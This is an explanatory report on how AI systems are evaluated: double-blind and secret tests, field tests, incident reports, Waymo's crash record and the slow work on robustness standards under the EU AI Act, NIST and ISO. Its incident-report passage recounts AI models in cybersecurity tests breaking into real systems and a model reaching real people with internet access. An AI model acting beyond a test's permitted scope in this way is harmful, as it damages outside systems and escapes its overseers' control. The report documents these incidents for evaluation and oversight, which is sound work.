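The simplest protection against contamination is to keep the questions secret. NIST's voluntary programme, described in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. Evaluators can also write new questions for each round. Both approaches cost money, and outsiders cannot check secret questions for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from different years are difficult to compare.

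Test questions are hard to keep secret when the model belongs to a company. If the evaluator sends questions to the company's servers, the company could store them. If the company sends its model to the evaluator, it risks losing valuable property. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way round this that Google DeepMind tried in August 2026. The company's model and the evaluator's questions both go into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware keeps its contents private. Each side approves the code that will run there, and cryptographic checks confirm that neither can see the other's material.

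OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing organisation AVERI tested the model on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Anthropic and AISI had tried a similar system in 2024, but only with GPT-2 and public data, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

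The pilot shows that the method works with real secrets, although it used a small, older model. The method requires special hardware and software, and the company cannot challenge a wrong mark because it cannot inspect the questions or answers. The company and the evaluator are blind to each other's material, but the model still receives every question and may recognise that it is a test. In a double-blind drug trial, by contrast, the patients do not know whether they are receiving the drug.

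### Field tests and incident reports

Field tests assess systems in realistic use. In the plan for its ARIA programme, NIST argues that testing systems in isolation makes real failures hard to anticipate. ARIA therefore adds field testers and people who deliberately try to cause failures. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the programme's pilot, which covered seven applications from five organisations. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a similar approach in Singapore, which in 2025 paired organisations already using AI applications with specialist testing firms.

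Such tests are slow, cover few systems and involve users and tasks specific to each application, so their results are hard to turn into a ranking. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In the July test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which let the model reach real people. AISI no longer gives models this access by default.

Incident reports can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI published its *Incident Report* a week later. Such reports can also change a company's overall judgement of risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

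Incident reports include only what someone noticed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to break into anything.

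### Waymo's operating record

An operating record counts both failures and the amount of use, so it can give a failure rate under real conditions. Waymo publishes one of the longest such records for an AI system. By June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas.

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal rules require. It uses police records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The table includes crashes that other drivers caused. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes.

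| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Injury in a collision at a junction | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 88 | 169 | −48% |

An estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human figure to account for them. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. In Austin, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The IIHS study covers a different period and different kinds of crash, so the two results do not contradict each other.

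The record is strong evidence that the taxis are in fewer injury crashes on ordinary city streets. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison, and the areas it covers have little snow. Waymo also considers the distance too short to draw a separate conclusion about deaths. By the rule of three, even 271.3 million miles without a particular kind of crash would be consistent with a rate as high as about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

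The figures also combine many versions of the software. If the latest version had driven 5 million miles and injured people as often as human drivers do, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%, so the headline figure would barely have shown the problem. Waymo relies on separate safety checks before it releases each version.

Some failures do not appear in a crash record. If several taxis drove into a stretch of road closed for construction but hit nothing, the 82% figure would stay the same, because it is based only on crashes with injuries.

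A fleet also differs from a population of human drivers in that its failures are not independent. Taxis that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same road closure.

Miles driven are a poor measure of the taxis' experience with road closures, since a taxi can drive a long way without meeting one. A more useful measure would be the share of closures that the taxis mishandled. If they met 300 closures and handled every one correctly, their true failure rate could still be about 1%, however many miles they had driven.

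## Why there is no standard test of robustness yet

Evaluators of language models and agents have no common unit for measuring robustness. Each decides what to vary, how to run the test and how to calculate the score, so readers can rarely compare one evaluator's published score with another's. Waymo, by contrast, can compare its taxis with human drivers because an injury crash is the same kind of event whoever is driving.

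### Eight choices behind a robustness score

| Choice | What evaluators broadly agree on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Robustness means keeping up performance when conditions change | Whether deliberate attacks count as robustness or security |
| Intended use | Evaluators should state it before testing | Which uses a general test should cover |
| Perturbations | Conventions for image classifiers, such as RobustBench's limit of 8/255 | How to choose and limit changes to prompts, tools and surroundings |
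| Harness | Evaluators should record the settings | One harness for all systems, or the best one for each |
| Scorer | The same scorer should mark every system, and people should check model judges | Which scorer to use |
| Number of runs | More than one | How many: the Princeton study used five per task, *Humanity's First Exam* six per prompt |
| Aggregation | Evaluators should publish the rule | Which rule to use |
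| Pass mark | Nothing general | Who sets it, and at what level |

Nearly all the agreement is about procedure, and much of it appears in the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Even the definition of robustness is not fully settled. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, includes withstanding attacks and broken components in robustness, while the EU AI Act treats attacks as a matter of cybersecurity.

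The choices still open can greatly change a result. Suppose each task has five reworded versions, and an agent has a 90% chance of solving any task as written and an 85% chance of solving any reworded version, with all results independent.

| Rule | Calculation | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on rewordings, divided by ordinary accuracy | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Share of tasks solved in all five rewordings, divided by ordinary accuracy | 0.85⁵ / 0.90 | 0.49 |
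| Share of tasks solved in all five rewordings, divided by the share solved in five runs of the original | 0.85⁵ / 0.90⁵ | 0.75 |

With a pass mark of 0.9, the agent passes only under the first rule. The second rule counts failures as effects of rewording even when ordinary inconsistency is partly the cause, but evaluators could defend using the first or third rule.

### Standards for a process and standards for a result

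A process standard sets out what an organisation must do, such as choose suitable tests, keep records and correct faults. A result standard defines a quantity precisely enough for two laboratories to get the same figure, and may also set a minimum value. Two companies can follow a process standard and still publish robustness scores that can't be compared.

EU lawmakers had measured results in mind when they wrote the AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, refers to legal metrology, the body of law that ensures a kilogram is the same on every shop's scales. Under the recital, developers should also declare performance levels in the instructions for use.

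Robustness is harder to standardise than data quality because the result depends partly on the changes that the evaluator makes. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes a technical report in which the standards body ETSI defines 18 measures of data quality. Researchers tried them on US census data, where about 31% of men but 11% of women counted as high earners. Under the ETSI report, a gap of that size is a warning sign of bias. Anyone with a copy of the dataset will calculate the same gap.

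### Article 15 and the European robustness standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the Act's main provision on robustness, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it does not define what level is appropriate. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to work with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not set a deadline or specify a test.

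*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity with machine-learning research. Its purpose is to help the people who write the standards and benchmarks, because legal and technical terms do not match well.

Article 15 does not apply yet. According to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues, the obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. One reason for the delay, according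 to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies should have the necessary standards before the requirements take effect.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing those standards. Once it publishes one, the European Commission reviews it and may list it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a listed standard gives a presumption of conformity, so authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

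Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development as of July 2026. One of the published standards, EN 18286, covers quality management, so it regulates how a company works rather than how its system scores. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 enters into force.

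The robustness standard is at a much earlier stage. The committee first combined accuracy and robustness in Part 2 of its trustworthiness framework, and comments on a draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects and lists no draft for Part 5. DIN's entry for Part 2 is misleading because it still shows the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary of the transparency standard.

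A separate cybersecurity standard, EN 18282, covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. Work on it began on 5 November 2024, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft includes criteria for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate for a given goal. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went out for formal consultation on 7 May 2026 and that publication is planned for 12 January 2027.

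If the cybersecurity standard appears on time, it will have taken about 26 months. At the same pace, the robustness standard would appear in October 2028, after both dates on which Article 15 starts to apply. The committee may work faster this time because it can reuse the earlier joint draft.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, leaving the comments for the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the accelerated process could undermine consensus. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the standards work more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

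### ISO/IEC, NIST and the international network

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 3, on statistical methods, was a draft in February 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). A shared statistical method would help laboratories analyse their results in the same way, but they would still need the same tasks and perturbations to get comparable scores. Portail Qualité also lists a series on testing AI and a standard on evaluating the accuracy of language systems, both in development.

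NIST has mostly chosen to guide evaluators rather than prescribe a test. It published draft guidelines on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments. ANSI contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests".

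The voluntary AI Technology Evaluation comes closer to a standard for results. NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring for the tests, which use hidden data (NIST, 2026). According to NIST, the first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they do not offer a general comparison of chatbots or agents.

Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers more of the practical work but does not set a common test. The network wants evaluators to use the same scoring criteria for every model, but lets them choose the number of runs, the metric and the rule for combining results. The guidance excludes agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including the paper by Rabanser and colleagues.

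Two evaluators can follow this guidance and still test a model on different questions. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's items to tune prompts and settings, and only the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Where a benchmark has no ready-made split, each evaluator makes one. Suppose two evaluators each draw 50 questions at random from the same 200, and the model would score 80% on the full set. The difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, even if they agreed on everything else. A published split would remove this problem.

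AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will focus on agents next. In February, AISI reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but no agreement on how to do it.

| Official work | What it standardises | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | A legal duty without a numerical level | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
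| EN 18286 | A company's quality management | In force since October 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun, no draft listed |
| EN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including attacks on models | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for testing neural networks | Draft dated February 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Practice in automated benchmarking | Draft, comments closed in March |
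| NIST AI 200-2 | A method for building one's own tests | Draft, comments closed in October |
| NIST AI Technology Evaluation | Data, metrics and scoring for particular tasks | Began in July with three image tasks |
| International network's guidance | Practice in automated evaluation | Published in July |

### What developers publish

Developers could compare their models on robustness without an official standard if they all reported the same benchmarks. They largely do this for capability. Stanford HAI checked which benchmarks the developers of seven leading models had reported, out of nine for capability and nine for safety and responsible AI. The table shows how many results they reported.

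| Model | Capability benchmarks | Safety and responsible AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

The five entries allow almost no comparison between models. GPT-5.2's only entry is for StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large might have a benchmark in common, so at most one of the 21 possible pairs of models can be compared on any of the nine benchmarks.

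Stanford HAI points out that developers run internal evaluations and attack their own models but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare, so the blanks do not mean that developers skipped safety testing. The count also depends on which benchmarks Stanford HAI chose, and developers have released newer models since. None of the nine benchmarks measures how harmless rewording or failing tools affect a model, so even a complete table would leave out much of robustness.

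Independent leaderboards do little to measure robustness. Stanford HAI found that the best-known ones mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling.

### Why agreement has been slow

Tests with the same label often measure different things. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), from the European Commission's research service, summarises a review of about 110 studies, which found that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they are meant to assess. "Hallucination rate", an example from outside robustness, covers two different measures in the Stanford HAI report. One leaderboard counts false information added to summaries, and its 15 models' rates run from 1.8% to 5.4%. Another uses Artificial Analysis's measure of wrong answers to factual questions, and its 26 models' rates run from 22% to 94%.

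Different uses also need different tests. Stanford HAI notes that a fairness measure for a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis, and the same is true of robustness. A telephone assistant must handle errors in speech recognition, while a coding agent must handle new versions of software libraries. Someone buying either one could not judge it by an average score across both tests. Even within one use, people can phrase a request in countless ways, and evaluators have no agreed measure of how much a new wording differs from the original.

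Models change faster than standards. The European cybersecurity standard is planned to take 26 months, as long as the time between the releases of the oldest and newest models in the Princeton study, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a committee chose test tasks at the start of that period, they could be too easy for the newest models by the end.

Developers also have commercial reasons not to publish robustness scores voluntarily. The Joint Research Centre warns that benchmarks made to impress customers can discourage self-criticism, and that competition for the top score can displace careful evaluation. A developer that publishes a poor robustness score gives its rivals an advantage, which it can avoid by publishing nothing, as most developers do. A test that every developer had to report would change these incentives.

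Closed models make standard results difficult to reproduce. An outside laboratory cannot keep a copy of a commercial model, so a test repeated six months later may use a different version. Developers are also disclosing less about their models. According to Stanford HAI, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers disclosure about training data, computing resources and effects after release, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

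### The case for common protocols now

In March 2026, researchers at Princeton, including some from the agent reliability study, urged NIST to add reliability to its benchmark guidelines. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they argue that the necessary tools already exist. They want NIST to:

- treat repeated runs as a basic requirement rather than an optional setting;
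- advise evaluators to choose benchmarks that allow rewording, simulated faults and confidence ratings;
- recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as averages;
- warn that a single run does not establish reliable performance.

The researchers also point to aviation's reliability targets as a model. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that governments and experts must close the gap promptly.

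Companies are already buying and deploying these systems without a common protocol, so each buyer has to run its own tests or rely on the results the developer chooses to report. The longer a standard takes, the more data is lost. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can test it under a later protocol, so researchers cannot tell whether its successors are more robust.

### The risk of fixing a poor measure

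In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline for a possible international standard, NIST declines to prescribe test methods because AI is developing fast and the methods are still changing. TechNet (2025), a US industry association, supports this approach. Its members include leading AI developers, who would be subject to any compulsory test and so have an interest in a flexible framework, but NIST's technical reason should still be considered on its merits.

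The Princeton study shows the danger of standardizing a test too early. The preprint cited in the comment to NIST still had the faulty formula for outcome consistency, and its test of tool failures was very mild because automatic retries hid most errors. If a regulator had copied both into a standard, it would have graded consistency wrongly and passed nearly every agent on handling tool failures.

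A test can also stop being useful, as SWE-bench Verified did within two years. Developers would have a stronger incentive to tune their models to a robustness test if passing it brought a presumption of conformity.

Training a model to handle one kind of change in its input may do little to help it handle others, as Taori and colleagues found with image classifiers. If a standard test covered only typos, developers could raise their scores by training models on typos, while paraphrases confused the models just as easily as before.

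These examples are good reasons not to fix a permanent set of questions, perturbations or pass marks, but much weaker reasons to delay requiring repeated runs, a baseline with the original wording and a record of every result. After the faulty consistency formula was corrected, anyone with the five marks for each Princeton task could recalculate consistency, so a standard that required evaluators to keep those marks would not have needed to change.

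### Common reports and shared results

A common reporting format is the easiest step because evaluators can keep using their own tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post written for the international network, treats good reporting as necessary for informed decisions. According to AISI, the Canadian AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold details such as dangerous biological data and working jailbreaks.

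If a report gave the result of every run, readers could calculate all three scores for the hypothetical agent at the start of this section (0.94, 0.49 and 0.75). They could then compare it with another agent under whichever rule they preferred, if both agents had faced the same rewordings. A reporting format cannot correct for different perturbations, and if it is voluntary, developers can still leave out bad results.

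Sharing results for individual questions conflicts with keeping the questions secret. Evaluators can reduce the conflict by publishing the scores for each question under a code number, without the question itself. Readers can then reanalyse the results, while an independent reviewer with access to the questions checks them for mistakes.

Secret questions also need replacing as models improve. The Joint Research Centre recommends benchmarks that change over time, to prevent gaming and contamination. Evaluators can keep scores comparable from year to year by running several systems on both the old and new versions and measuring the difference in difficulty.

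### A standard for one use at a time

People can agree on a test more easily when it covers a single use, because they share a purpose and know the consequences of a failure. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announces AI 200-2, notes that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between applications. AISI reports that the French institute in the international network advises evaluators to start with the decision a test will inform. The Singaporean institute discusses how to build realistic test environments and measure both the outcome and how the system reached it.

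A group of airlines could, for example, settle all eight choices for assistants that handle refunds:

| Choice | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Property | Correct refunds when customers phrase requests differently; a separate test covers attacks |
| Intended use | Refunds of up to £500 without human approval |
| Perturbations | Five rewordings of each task from a secret pool, new each year, after people have checked that the meaning is unchanged |
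| Harness | The complete product, with the settings that customers will use |
| Scorer | A program that compares the final booking and payment records with the correct ones |
| Number of runs | Five with the original wording and one with each rewording |
| Aggregation | Share of tasks with five correct results, published separately for the original and reworded versions |
| Pass mark | A minimum for both shares, based on the cost of a wrong refund and met by the whole 95% confidence interval |

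This test would let an airline compare two refund assistants, but not a refund assistant with a coding agent. It would measure robustness only to the kinds of rewording in the pool, so the airlines would have to add new kinds from real complaints and failed requests. Someone independent of the suppliers would need to keep the pool secret and run the tests, and the airlines would have to pay for new tasks every year.
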